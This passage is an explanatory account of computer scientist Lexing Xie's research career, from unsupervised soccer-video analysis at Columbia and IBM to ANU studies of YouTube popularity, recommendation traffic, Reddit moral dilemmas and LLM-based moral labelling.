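# Lexing Xie: career from Columbia and IBM Research to computational media at the Australian National University

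## What did Lexing Xie work on at Columbia and IBM Research?

Lexing Xie is a professor of computer science at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where she leads the Computational Media Lab and directs the Integrated AI Network, according to ANU's *Professor Lexing Xie* page. She trained as an electrical engineer and began in multimedia analysis, which uses computers to find structure and meaning in video, images, sound and accompanying text. Much of her later work is about online attention, which includes the views, watch time and shares that people give to items on the internet. Recommender systems, the software that chooses which items a platform shows each user, direct part of that attention.

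A biography on Columbia University's website, written while she was at IBM, supplies the dates of her degrees and her start at IBM; the ANU date comes from the affiliation printed on her 2011 papers:

- 2000: bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, Tsinghua University, Beijing
- 2002 and 2005: master's degree and PhD in electrical engineering, Columbia University, New York
- from 2005: postdoctoral fellow, then research staff member, at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in Hawthorne, New York
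- by 2011: ANU

At Columbia she joined the Digital Video and Multimedia (DVMM) group of Shih-Fu Chang, who had built some of the earliest search engines for images and video. Chang (2023) lists her in his *CV* among the PhD students he advised. Her dissertation, *Unsupervised Pattern Discovery for Multimedia Sequences*, is dated August 2005 in Columbia University's *Thesis* list.

### Finding patterns in video without labels

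Xie tested much of her doctoral work on soccer videos. Breaks in play take up about 40% of a soccer broadcast, so a program that can tell play from breaks lets viewers skip a lot. In 2002 Xie, Chang and colleagues, in *Structure Analysis of Soccer Video with Hidden Markov Models*, did this with supervised learning, which means training on examples that people have already labelled. They chose two measurements to suit the sport: how much of the frame its dominant colour fills (usually the green of the pitch) and how much motion there is. The system classified 83.5% of the material correctly.

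With this approach, somebody has to decide beforehand which structures matter, label the examples and choose the measurements, then do it all again for baseball or surveillance footage. In her thesis work, Xie tried to remove those steps. The program would take unlabelled video and find segments that recur with similar statistics, and a person would then interpret them.

Her main tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats a recording as a series of measurements produced by a sequence of unobserved states. Each state has its own probability distribution over measurements, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. A standard algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states from the measurements.

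In *Unsupervised Mining of Statistical Temporal Structures in Video* (2003), Xie, Chang and colleagues used a two-level hierarchical hidden Markov model. The upper states stand for events, such as play and break. Each contains a smaller hidden Markov model whose states stand for variations within the event, such as a wide shot and a close-up. Only the lower states produce measurements, and the upper level can change only when the lower model reaches an exit state. This keeps a cut between cameras from counting as a new event.

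Fitting such a model without labels starts from random parameters. The program estimates which state probably produced each moment of video, recalculates the parameters to suit those estimates, and repeats. That procedure needs a fixed number of states, which in an unfamiliar domain nobody knows. So the program also proposes random changes to the model: splitting a state, merging two, or moving lower states to different parents. It accepts or rejects each proposal with a probability that depends partly on a score called the Bayesian information criterion:

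BIC = λ log P(X | Θ) − ½ |Θ| log T

Here X is the sequence of measurements, Θ the model's parameters, |Θ| the number of free parameters and T the number of time samples. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises a large model. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Multilevel Statistical Video Structures Using Hierarchical Hidden Markov Models*, Xie, Chang and colleagues (2003) set the weight λ to 1/16 by experiment.

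There remained the choice of measurements, or features. The selection method in the longer 2003 paper works like this:

1. Pick a few features at random, fit a model to them, and use the resulting sequence of states as a reference labelling of the video.
2. Fit a separate model to each remaining feature. Keep the features whose labellings share the most information with the reference, meaning that knowing one labelling removes much of the uncertainty about the other.
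3. Drop redundant features. If leaving a feature out changes the decoded states by less than 5%, the others already carry its information.
4. Set this group aside and start again with what is left, until no features remain.
5. Rank the groups with a version of the BIC adjusted for the number of features, and have a person inspect the segments that each group's model picks out.

The main accuracy test used a 25-minute clip of a Korean soccer broadcast, sampled every tenth of a second. For this comparison the researchers kept the two hand-picked features from 2002. They ran each method 15 times from random starting points and checked every sample against manual labels of play and break.

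| Model | Trained on labels? | Number of states | Median accuracy | Spread (half the interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models | Yes | Fixed | 75.5% | 1.8% |
| Hierarchical | Yes | Fixed | 75.0% | 2.0% |
| Hierarchical | No | Fixed | 75.0% | 1.2% |
| Hierarchical | No | Learned at the lower level | 75.7% | 1.1% |
| Hierarchical | No | Learned at both levels | 75.2% | 1.3% |

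Xie and colleagues called the unsupervised result slightly better than the supervised one, but the gaps are smaller than the spread, so it is safer to call it a tie. A tie is still respectable, because the supervised models had the advantage of being trained and tested on the same clip. However, the hand-picked features introduced some knowledge of soccer. For comparison, a program that always answered "play" would score around 60%.

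Automatic feature selection is the better test of the original ambition. From a pool of nine visual and audio features, the program chose dominant colour and horizontal camera movement for the Korean clip, and dominant colour and sound volume for a 15-minute Spanish one. Accuracy was 74.5% and 74.8%, so it fell very little without the hand-picked features. In a half-hour baseball clip, the program found two clusters, one mostly of pitching and field shots, the other mostly of cutaways, scoreboards and breaks. That result is suggestive at best, because there were no labels to score it against and Xie herself judged what the clusters contained.

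Sport also suits this method because the rules of the game and the habits of broadcasters create regular visual patterns, whereas news video is much less regular. In a later part of the project, described in *Finding Meaningful Video Structure in News with Associated Text*, Xie linked words from the speech transcript to the patterns the program had found. She counted which words and patterns occurred together and also used models from machine translation, treating patterns as one language and words as the other.

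### Concept detection and video search at IBM

Xie was the only winner of IBM Research's Josef Raviv Memorial postdoctoral fellowship in computer science and engineering in 2005, and she stayed on as a research staff member. She had connections at the laboratory through Chang, who held a visiting post there from 2004 to 2006. John R. Smith, Chang's first PhD graduate, had also gone to IBM and became one of Xie's regular co-authors.

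The software from her doctoral work found patterns that were named later, whereas much of the IBM work started from the names. A concept detector is a classifier that scores how likely a shot is to show a named thing. With enough detectors, a search engine can translate a typed query into concepts and rank shots by their scores, even if nobody has described the video in words. IBM built this into a product, the IBM Multimedia Analysis and Retrieval System (IMARS). Chang's group contributed to it, and Xie co-wrote the 2008 paper on the system listed in Webis' *Lexing Xie* bibliography.

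Judging by Columbia University's list of her publications, she worked on expanding a query with related concepts, combining evidence from several media in one search, and learning many concepts together. She also co-wrote IBM's 2006, 2007 and 2008 papers for TRECVID, a video-search evaluation that the US standards institute NIST runs. She continued her thesis topic in a 2006 paper with Chang, which looked for patterns in streams of visual concepts, whereas the soccer work had used colour and motion.

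In April 2008 Xie, Hari Sundaram and M. Campbell published a long review, *Event Mining in Multimedia Streams*, in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. It treats an event as a real-world occurrence that unfolds over space and time, and groups existing systems by the problem they address. For example, detecting a known action in continuous surveillance footage requires different methods from finding unknown events in edited film or sorting a personal photo collection by occasion. Xie had been working on the photo problem too. In 2007 she, Sundaram and B. Shevade used information about people's social networks to help label pictures of events. Their paper was one of several from these years to win a student paper award.

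### Tracking reused clips on YouTube

Xie's best-documented project of the period, on what she and her colleagues called visual memes, began at IBM and continued after she moved to the Australian National University (ANU). ANU's biography places the IBM job first but gives no date for the move, though the affiliations on her papers help narrow it down. On her page *Lexing Xie*, whose newest papers date from October 2008, she still gave IBM as her current employer. *Tracking Visual Memes in Rich-Media Social Communities* (Xie, Natsev and colleagues, 2011) lists her at ANU. An extended account, *Tracking Large-Scale Video Remix in Real-World Events* (Xie, Natsev and colleagues, 2012), notes that she did an early part of the work at IBM and that the team collected the videos between May 2009 and March 2010. She therefore probably left IBM after the spring of 2009, and had joined ANU by 2011.

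In this work, a visual meme is a short segment of video that more than one person has reposted, often inside a new video. The reason for tracking memes was that reposting takes effort, and so indicates more interest than a click or a "like". Researchers could follow retweets on Twitter, but YouTube kept no record of who had borrowed from whom, so the only trace of borrowing was in the images themselves.

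To find those traces, the program cut each video into shots, kept one frame from each shot, trimmed its borders and corrected its contrast. It then described the frame with 332 numbers that record which colours tend to lie close together. It gave extra weight to a cross-shaped area in the middle, because captions and logos usually sit near the edges. It treated frames with similar enough numbers as copies.

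Comparing every pair of frames would take about N² comparisons for N shots, or a trillion for a million shots. The researchers used an approximate index that checked only about √N candidates per frame, cutting the total to roughly N√N and making the search hundreds of times faster or more. The program then chained matches together, so if frame A matched B and B matched C, all three belonged to one meme. It discarded clusters confined to a single video or uploader.

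In *Visual memes in social media*, Xie, Natsev and colleagues (2011) applied the method to more than two million shots. The two large collections covered Iranian politics around the disputed 2009 election (23,049 videos) and the swine flu epidemic (31,488 videos). On a smaller collection about the US housing market, 96.6% of the pairs that the program matched were real copies, and it found 80.7% of the copies in the collection. Those figures may somewhat overstate the program's accuracy, since the researchers also tuned the system on the housing videos and relied on one person's annotations.

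Borrowing was common, but its extent varied by topic. In the Iran collection, 58% of videos contained at least one meme, and 70% of uploaders took part. For swine flu, the shares were 32% and 45%. The claim in the 2011 abstract that over half of the videos contain remixed material therefore holds only for the Iran collection.

Once the program knew which videos shared a clip, and when each appeared, the researchers could treat the clips as links between people. They gave each video an influence score by adding up, over all the memes in it,

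(number of later videos with the meme) ÷ (1 + number of earlier videos with the meme).

If 101 videos contain the same clip, the first to appear scores 100 for it, the fifty-first scores 50/51, or just under 1, and the last scores 0. A video scores high when it uses a clip early and many others use it later. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot establish who copied whom, because two uploaders may have taken the clip from the same television broadcast.

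The scores showed different patterns in the two events. For Iran, one of the most influential uploaders had posted only a few videos but was among the first to post the shooting of Neda Soltan, which became the symbol of the protests. Others, apparently volunteer activists, posted many videos and passed on material already circulating. News organisations scored low, partly because the Iranian government had restricted foreign reporters. For swine flu, news organisations were the prolific distributors, and the few uploaders with high influence per video had all reposted the same 1976 government health film.

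The researchers also tried to predict, from a meme's first day, how often and for how long people would repost it. Measures of the uploaders' connections and influence were better predictors than the number of first-day copies, and the words attached to the videos were the best single predictor. The 2012 account gives average errors for the Iran videos of about 2% for the number of reposts and 17% for lifespan. These figures look too low. The mean squared errors, on a logarithmic scale, are 0.015 and 0.13. Taking the square root before converting back gives typical errors of a factor of about 1.3 for reposts and 2.3 for lifespan. This conversion does not affect the ranking of the predictors.

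An observation about view counts mattered most for Xie's later research. The four most-viewed videos in the Iran collection contained no memes and were unrelated to Iran; the top one was a music video. The chance of finding a meme rose above the collection's average only beyond the 1,600 most-viewed videos. Xie and colleagues attributed this partly to irrelevant search results and partly to a rich-get-richer effect, in which YouTube's recommendations and promotions added views to videos that were already popular. At ANU, Xie studied how videos become popular.

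## What did the Computational Media Lab find out about online popularity, and who did the work?

Xie leads the ANU Computational Media Lab, which uses machine learning and optimisation to study online media and their users. Its members have worked on topics including image captions, automated planning and algorithmic fairness, but the first interest Xie lists on the lab's members page is popularity on social media.

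In 2015 Honglin Yu, Xie and Scott Sanner published a study of how views of YouTube videos change over time. The ANU Computational Media Lab released the study's data, which cover about 171,000 videos, with the paper. They found that views often rose and fell in several phases, whereas many earlier models allowed for only one burst and then a decline. Sanner and Xie then worked on a model that could explain these patterns. Sanner also co-supervised a doctoral student at the lab.

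### Outside promotion and word of mouth

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who had come to ANU from Lyon, was the first author of that model. In *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues divided a video's views into those that come from outside promotion, such as a tweet that links to the video, and those that come from word of mouth, where one view leads to another. Word of mouth is a loose label here, because it also includes views from YouTube's own recommendations. The team presented the work at the 2017 World Wide Web conference in Perth.

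They started from the Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use it to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here, each event is a view. The rate of new views at any moment is the effect of current promotion plus a contribution from every earlier view, and each contribution fades with time.

There were two obstacles to using it on YouTube. The site published daily totals, not the time of each view, and the computing needed to fit a Hawkes process grows with the square of the number of events, which is hopeless for a video with millions of views. So the researchers averaged over all the sequences of views that could have occurred. The result, the Hawkes Intensity Process (HIP), gives the expected number of views each day:

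ξ[t] = μ s[t] + C Σ ξ[t − τ] (τ + c)^−(1 + θ), summed over τ = 1, 2, …, t

- ξ[t] is the expected number of views on day t.
- s[t] is the amount of outside promotion on day t, measured in shares or tweets. It also includes an initial burst and a constant daily amount, both estimated, for promotion that nobody recorded.
- μ is the video's sensitivity to promotion: the number of views that one share or tweet brings directly.
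- τ counts days back from day t, so ξ[t − τ] is the expected number of views τ days earlier.
- C sets the overall strength of word of mouth. It combines the quality of the video with the average influence of the people who watch it.
- c is a small positive number that keeps the effect of very recent views from becoming infinite.
- θ sets how fast the effect of a past view fades. A larger θ means that people forget the video sooner.

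The first term represents promotion and the second represents word of mouth. For each video, a program searches for the values that bring the curve closest to the actual daily views.

Suppose that each view leads to 0.5 further views on average. One initial view leads to 0.5 of a view, those lead to 0.25, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

One initial view therefore leads to two views in total, counting itself. If a single share directly brings ten views (μ = 10), it will eventually bring 20. If each view leads to 0.9 more, the multiplier is 10, and if each leads to 1 or more, the total has no limit. No real video can stay in that last state for long, because there are only so many people to watch it.

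Multiplying μ by this total response gives the number of views to expect from one more share. One short gaming video could expect 598. About 4% of the videos could expect less than one view per thousand shares, and the researchers called these unpromotable. Among the most popular videos, those in film and animation tended to be highly sensitive to promotion, while gaming videos had stronger word of mouth.

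To test HIP, the team collected 1.06 billion tweets from May to December 2014 that mentioned 81.9 million YouTube videos. They kept the 13,738 videos that had at least 100 tweets and 100 shares in their first 120 days. They fitted HIP to days 1 to 90, forecast the views for days 91 to 120, and compared each video's forecast popularity rank with its actual rank. HIP was off by 4.96 percentile points on average, so a video at the 60th percentile might be forecast at the 65th. The best rival method, a linear regression that also used the share counts, was off by 6.94 points. HIP's advantage was larger on the 4,006 videos that had a surge of outside promotion during the forecast month (an average error of 5.11 points against 9.24).

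These results are good, but they aren't predictions in the everyday sense, because the researchers gave both methods the real number of shares for days 91 to 120, which nobody could have known on day 90. The test shows how well HIP converts a known amount of promotion into views. HIP would suit a publisher planning a campaign, provided that shares cause views. That's doubtful, since YouTube counted shares through a button under the video, and people who press it have usually come to watch. More views therefore also produce more shares. Rizoiu and colleagues checked whether past shares helped predict views, or past views helped predict shares, and found no consistent pattern in either direction.

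Their example of a sleeper hit has the same problem. A video about a brain disorder had 36 shares and 15,687 views in its first 90 days, then 229 shares and 2.42 million views in the next 30. HIP had marked it as a video with high potential, but the fitted word-of-mouth response was about 7 × 10^72 views for each initial view. The figure is impossibly large as a forecast because, in the fitted model, each view leads to more than one other and the audience has no limit. HIP did worst when it had little or no recorded promotion to work with, for example when people were discussing a video in forums that the researchers couldn't see.

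### Views and watch time

A view records a click on a video, but the viewer may have left after ten seconds. Siqi Wu, a doctoral student supervised by Xie and Rizoiu, studied what viewers do after they click. *Beyond Views* (Wu, Rizoiu and Xie, 2017) describes a cooking channel whose videos had 159,508 views on average, but whose viewers watched only 18% of each one. A political entertainment channel had far fewer views, but its viewers typically watched more than 80%.

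How closely views match watch time depends on the subject. For the music videos with the most views and those with the most total watch time, the researchers found that the two rankings largely agreed (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). For news, the correlation was −0.34. A recommender system designed to maximize views would therefore promote quite different news videos from one designed to maximize watch time.

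Watch time favors long videos because they can collect more minutes, while the percentage watched favors short ones because few people finish a three-hour video. Length alone accounted for over 58% of the variation in percentage watched. Wu and colleagues corrected for this with a measure called relative engagement. They sorted videos into up to 1,000 groups by length, then ranked each video within its group by average percentage watched. A score of 0.9 means that the video had a higher average percentage watched than 90% of videos of about the same length.

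| Video | Length | Average share watched | Relative engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children doing karate | About 5 minutes | 70% | 0.96 |
| Colours for toddlers | About 5 minutes | 21% | 0.07 |
| Live fighting show | 3 hours 49 minutes | 19% | 0.99 |

The main dataset had 5,331,204 YouTube videos from about 1.26 million channels, all uploaded in July and August 2016. Each had been mentioned on Twitter and had at least 100 views in its first 30 days. Relative engagement was much steadier than view counts. It changed by less than 0.1 between day 7 and day 30 for 92.7% of videos, although part of that steadiness comes from using a running average.

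Because engagement changes so little, the researchers tried to predict it before upload. Their linear regression used each video's length, category, language, picture definition and topics, along with the channel's record. They trained it on the first 51 days of videos and tested it on 875,865 videos from the last 11 days. They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in engagement between videos that the predictions account for.

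For percentage watched, R² reached 0.77, the figure given in the abstract, but much of that comes simply from the video's length. For relative engagement, which removes the effect of length, R² was 0.45. The channel's record was by far the most useful input and reached 0.42 alone, so the finding is mostly that channels keep performing as they did before. YouTube's topic labels don't fully meet the requirement that inputs be available before upload, because they draw partly on how viewers behave. This probably had little effect on the result, since the topics added so little to the channel's record.

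Wu and colleagues also proposed relative engagement as a stand-in for quality. This is supported by the 2016 Billboard Hot 100, where 44 of 63 videos scored above 0.9. But one of their own failed predictions is a good argument against it, because it suggests that the score measures what keeps people watching, which may or may not be good. A radio channel had posted six three-hour videos about the US election, which scored 0.08 on average. Two more of similar length and style scored 1.0, probably because they discussed conspiracy theories and advertised them in the title.

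### How many views do recommendations drive?

HIP dealt with each video alone, although on YouTube every video appears beside links to others. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2019), in *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks*, tried to measure how many views pass along those links. The paper won an honourable mention at its conference. They chose music videos from Vevo, a service that distributes the major record companies' videos on YouTube, and built the network like this:

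1. Find Vevo artists active in six English-speaking countries, starting from tweets that mention YouTube videos. This gave 4,435 artists and 60,740 videos, with 310 million views a day between them.
2. Every day for nine weeks, from 1 September to 2 November 2018, download YouTube's list of relevant videos for each one. Unlike the panel on the web page, this list is the same for every user.
3. Draw a link from each video to any Vevo videos among the first 15 on its list. The video at the top of the list had an 84% chance of also appearing in the panel that a logged-out visitor would see, and the one in fifteenth place about 35%.

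The network had about 364,000 links on an average day. In a core made up of 23.1% of the videos, viewers could get from any video to any other by following links. This core took 82.6% of the views. Another 68.5% of videos led into the core but could not be reached from it, and they had only 12.7% of the views. Links at every level of popularity pointed disproportionately towards more popular videos, which fits the rich-get-richer effect that Xie had suspected in the visual-meme data. However, the size of the core depends heavily on the cut-off, and it grew to 77% of videos when the researchers used 50 places on the list instead of 15.

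A quarter of all links appeared on only one day, so for the main estimate the team kept links that were present almost throughout. They also left out target videos with fewer than 100 views a day. This reduced the network to 52,758 links pointing to 13,710 videos. They then predicted each video's views from its own past and from the videos that linked to it:

ŷ_v[t] = Σ α_τ y_v[t − τ] + Σ β_u y_u[t]

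Here ŷ_v[t] is the predicted number of views of video v on day t, and y_v[t − τ] is the actual number τ days earlier, with τ running from 1 to 7. The weights α_τ determine how much each of those days counts towards the prediction. In the second sum, y_u[t] is the number of views on day t of a video u that links to v, and β_u, which must lie between 0 and 1, is the estimated chance that someone watching u clicks through to v. If u has 10,000 views and β_u is 0.02, the link adds 200 views to the prediction for v.

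Adding the links cut the prediction error by about 10% compared with a neural network that used only each video's own history. On average, the model attributed 31.4% of a video's views to the links. Of that traffic, 85.9% ran between videos by the same artist. The links also seemed to help some less prominent artists, such as the rapper J-Kwon, who rose 26 percentile points in the popularity ranking.

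The 31.4% applies only to the 13,710 videos with lasting links, not to YouTube as a whole. It also doesn't show that the recommendations caused those views. When Adele released "Hello" in October 2015, views of her older videos jumped at the same time. Some people will have followed links from "Hello", but others probably heard the news and searched for her earlier songs. The model can't separate these two sources of views, so its estimate of traffic from links may include both. Shared causes like this are most likely between videos by the same artist, and most of the estimated traffic was between such videos.

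The study's comparisons are also a reason for caution. After removing trends and weekly cycles, the researchers found correlated views in 50% of pairs with a lasting link, but also in 41% of pairs with an occasional link and 22% of randomly chosen pairs with no link. YouTube has also used records of which videos people watch together to choose its recommendations, so viewing habits can lead to links as well as result from them. The study could also understate the effect of links, because the data leave out links from videos outside Vevo. Becky G's "Cuando Te Bese" averaged 2.4 million views a day with almost no links from the rest of the collection.

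Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that artists gain attention "because of" the network, which is a stronger claim than observational data can support. Measuring this effect directly would require an experiment that hid recommendations from randomly chosen users, and only YouTube could run it.

### Twitter bots, and where the researchers went next

The lab applied similar ideas to politics in *#DebateNight* (Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues, 2018), which studied 6.5 million tweets by 1.5 million users around the first US presidential debate on 26 September 2016. Twitter credited every retweet to the original author, so the researchers estimated who had passed a message to whom by assuming that people prefer to retweet recent posts and accounts with many followers. They measured a user's influence as the expected amount of later retweeting that the user's tweets set off. An automated tool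 called BotOrNot scored each account from 0 (probably human) to 1 (probably a bot), and the team counted accounts scoring 0.6 or more as bots and those scoring 0.2 or less as humans. The average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human, but bots varied a lot. A few had huge followings, while the median bot had fewer followers than the median human. The researchers also warned that BotOrNot often labels accounts run by teams, such as those of organisations, as bots. They had chosen a threshold of 0.6 over the usual 0.5 after finding real people among the supposed bots in a sample of 100, but this reduced such mistakes by only 3%. They therefore cautioned against claiming that bots dominated political activity on Twitter.

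Rizoiu had moved to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) by 2019, where he leads the Behavioural Data Science Lab. The members page of the ANU Computational Media Lab lists him as an adjunct fellow at ANU. He told UTS (2024) that he had begun with popularity and virality as theoretical questions, then reasoned that the same tools should work on misinformation because it is a type of information. One of his current problems is when to rebut a false story, because a rebuttal can also spread it and so counts as outside promotion in HIP.

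His work has had defence connections since his time at ANU, where the US Air Force Research Laboratory helped to fund both HIP and the debate study. UTS (2023) reported that he was Academic of the Year at the 2023 Australian Defence Industry Awards. He later became director of the Defence Innovation Network, which connects nine universities, including ANU and UTS, with defence and industry. The undated announcement mentions a 2025 prize shortlist, so he took the job in 2025 or later.

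Wu was a software engineer in Hangzhou before starting the ANU doctorate in 2016, and was one of four people in Australia to receive a Google PhD Fellowship in 2018. Wu finished the thesis, on measuring collective attention to online content, in September 2020, then became a research fellow at the University of Michigan, working with Paul Resnick on political discussion and harmful content online. Wu joined Indiana University Bloomington as an assistant professor in autumn 2024. A recent project there is closer to the kind of experiment that the Vevo data did not allow. According to CCMC (2026), a group in Indiana's computing school, Wu and Yueru Yan set up TikTok accounts that imitated users with different political leanings, and found that TikTok ranked the comments under videos differently for each.

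Two other members of the lab worked mainly on images and visualisation. Alexander Mathews developed image-captioning systems with Xie and Xuming He, including SemStyle (2018), which writes captions in the style of romantic novels. Minjeong Shin led work on Influence Flowers (2019), an interactive tool that maps the influence of researchers, institutions and topics on one another. She later helped build AttentionFlow, which lets people explore the Vevo network.

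## How did Xie's research extend to moral judgement and the design of platforms?

Around 2019 Xie began working with philosophers through Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI), an ANU initiative that combines philosophy, computing, law and social science to study AI in society. The philosopher Seth Lazar was its first leader. According to ANU's launch announcement, the university promised it more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years. Its stated aim was to design AI that promotes "Australian values". Lazar added that Australians disagree about what those values are, so any values built into machines should have democratic backing.

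Sources disagree about when HMI began. A University of Texas talk notice, *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), gives 2018, while ANU's 2020 guide for prospective PhD students gives 2019. Both dates are reasonable. The team pitched for the university's money against three rivals in September 2018, according to *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018) on the blog Higher Education Whisperer, and ANU launched HMI publicly on 9 August 2019.

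By 2020 HMI had ten chief investigators and nine research fellows. One of its four themes, personalisation, was close to Xie's existing work because it concerned how to distribute attention fairly when algorithms allocate it. By 2023 Xie was the director and HMI had more than 40 members.

It is unclear whether HMI still runs. Xie's slides for a June 2025 talk, *An Optimisation View of Online Attention Markets* (2025), list her lab and the Integrated AI Network, which she now directs, but not HMI. The network also works on ethical and inclusive human-machine interaction, so it may have taken over some of HMI's work.

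### What cars might teach us about AI

In July 2019 Xie marked HMI's launch with an essay on her lab's website, "AI and Cars - a Historical Analogy". It is probably her most direct public statement on how society adapts to AI. She follows three timelines in the history of the car and asks what each might mean for AI.

Xie first compared machine-learning algorithms to engines. Steam, petrol, diesel and electric engines existed side by side for long periods, and she expected different algorithms to do the same. Neural networks were the most popular kind, but she thought simpler methods would remain useful, so she advised students to learn a broad range of mathematics. She also wondered what the machine-learning equivalent of the Model T, the first car to sell to a mass market, would look like. ChatGPT, released three years later, is an obvious candidate.

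The second timeline is British road law, and especially the speed limit:

- 1861: 10 mph on open roads and 5 mph in inhabited areas
- 1865: 4 mph and 2 mph, with a man carrying a red flag in front of vehicles that hauled several wagons
- 1896: 14 mph
- 1903: 20 mph, along with a new crime of reckless driving
- 1930: no limit, because the old one was hard to enforce
- 1934: 30 mph in built-up areas, after a record 7,343 deaths

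Xie's main lesson, drawn from 1934, is that regulation shouldn't wait for a record number of accidents. She thought AI companies should disclose what data they collect and how they use it, much as carmakers must meet emission standards. She also asked whether AI practitioners should need a licence, and who should be liable when a system fails. But early rules can also be bad, as in her own account of the 1865 limits, which she blames on lobbying by railway and horse-carriage interests.

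The third timeline covers everything else that made cars practical, from dashboards to body styles. Some of these parts have direct counterparts in machine learning, where engineers already use dashboards to monitor their systems. Driving also went from a job for chauffeurs to an ordinary skill, and Xie asked what it would take for machine learning to become as accessible.

She ends with two limits to the comparison. First, the private car is itself under challenge because of accidents, traffic and pollution. Second, cars have designers, drivers and passengers, but it is unclear whether someone using a recommender system is a driver or a passenger. The second limit is serious for her argument about regulation, because much of the road law she describes applies to drivers.

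### A hundred thousand everyday dilemmas

Xie also worked with the ANU philosopher Colin Klein through HMI. Philosophers often study moral judgement with invented cases, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Klein, Xie and their colleagues wanted ordinary cases, and found them on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a recent conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters give verdicts, and after 18 hours the verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official one.

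Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, collected 108,307 posts from 2013 to April 2020. Six of the researchers first tried sorting a small sample by hand, but their labels agreed only about 30% of the time. They then combined software with human judgement:

1. An algorithm called latent Dirichlet allocation grouped the 102,998 posts from before 2020 into 70 clusters, using words that tend to occur together. It treats each post as a mixture of clusters, so a post can be partly about family and partly about money.
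2. Three researchers independently named each cluster after seeing its ten most probable words and six posts. They chose identical names for 17 clusters and similar ones for 41. Another nine needed discussion, and three never got a name.
3. The team merged clusters with the same name. This left 47 topics, which covered 93.5% of the posts.
4. The team recruited 285 people online to check whether the topics suited individual posts.

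For posts from 2020, which the algorithm was not trained on, participants chose at least one of its top two topics 81.9% of the time. That test was fairly easy to pass because the algorithm had suggested all four topics offered. In a more convincing version, two of the four topics were random, and participants picked one of the top two in 88.4% of answers and each random topic in only about 8%.

People often chose more than one topic, so the researchers described each post by a pair. To find pairs that occur unusually often, they used pointwise mutual information:

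PMI = log₂ [ share of posts with both topics ÷ (share with the first × share with the second) ]

Suppose 10% of posts involve food and 5% involve race. If the topics were unrelated, 0.5% of posts would involve both. If the real figure is 1%, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is 1. A score of zero means no association, and a negative score means the topics appear together less often than expected by chance.

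Some of the high-scoring pairs are easy to understand, such as race with jokes or children with religion. Others, such as restaurants with music, combine topics that seem to have little to do with morality on their own. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that these conflicts depend on background expectations about how people should behave, but they did not test that explanation.

They also counted words linked to the five moral foundations, a psychological classification of moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Verdicts against the poster used sanctity words more often when a post combined family and money than when it involved either topic in general. Posts about family and religion often used both loyalty and sanctity words, while the verdicts concentrated on sanctity. So commenters don't simply accept the poster's framing of the problem. The detailed findings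 are less certain, because 43% of the verdicts contained no words from the moral dictionary, and longer comments are more likely to contain one by chance.

The sample represents people who choose to post and comment on one English-language forum, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not represent Reddit users or the general public. The forum also bans posts about violence, revenge and reproductive autonomy, so the 47 topics leave out some of the most serious moral questions.

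### Do other people's verdicts change minds?

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) later used the forum's verdicts in an experiment, reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They gave 2,159 people two dilemmas each from a set of 135. Participants judged whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They then saw, without any arguments, how Reddit users had split, how certain each side sounded, both, or neither, and judged again.

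The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the person changed sides or became less confident. This happened in 5.3% of cases in the control group, 10.6% when people saw only certainty, 15.9% when they saw only the split, and 12.1% when they saw both. Among people who saw only the split, 27.3% of judgements weakened when the person was in the minority, compared with 7.9% when the person was in the majority.

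Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that the displays caused these changes. The evidence is weaker for Chen and colleagues' suggestion that confident allies may help a minority resist pressure. When people saw both kinds of information, minority judgements weakened in 18.1% of cases where their own side was at least as certain as the other and 20.3% where it was less certain, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect was clear only among people in the majority (4.0% against 11.7%). The experiment measured only immediate changes and can't show whether the new judgements were better.

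### Labelling morals and values with language models

The word-counting dictionary had missed much of the moral content in Reddit verdicts. One commenter appealed to fairness by criticising somebody for firing a bereaved employee without giving him a chance to improve, but the comment contained none of the dictionary's words. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used large language models to identify moral content instead. Ziyu Chen, who was first author on both this paper and the experiment, worked on them with Xie at ANU.

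MoVa is a collection of 16 datasets and a method for labelling them. The texts include tweets, news, Reddit comments, arguments and questionnaires. The labels come from four schemes: the moral foundations, Shalom Schwartz's ten human values, seven kinds of cooperation, and Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "do not deceive".

Earlier researchers usually asked a model about one value at a time. Covering the five moral foundations therefore took five separate requests, such as whether a text involves care or whether it involves fairness. MoVa lists all five in one prompt and has the model mark each as relevant or not in a single answer. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which are now well behind the best models.

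The results below are for GPT-4o-mini and use two scores, F1 and AUC. F1 combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a text that involves the value than to one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Mformer is an earlier set of classifiers from Xie's group, trained specifically on moral foundations.

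| Texts | Value | Score | All at once | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Authority | F1 | 0.43 | 0.21, one at a time |
| Reddit comments | Sanctity | F1 | 0.38 | 0.14, one at a time |
| Arguments | Loyalty | AUC | 0.83 | 0.85, Mformer |
| Arguments | Sanctity | AUC | 0.82 | 0.83, Mformer |
| Psychologists' short scenarios | Liberty | F1 | 0.97 | 0.87, DeepSeek-V3 with the same prompt |

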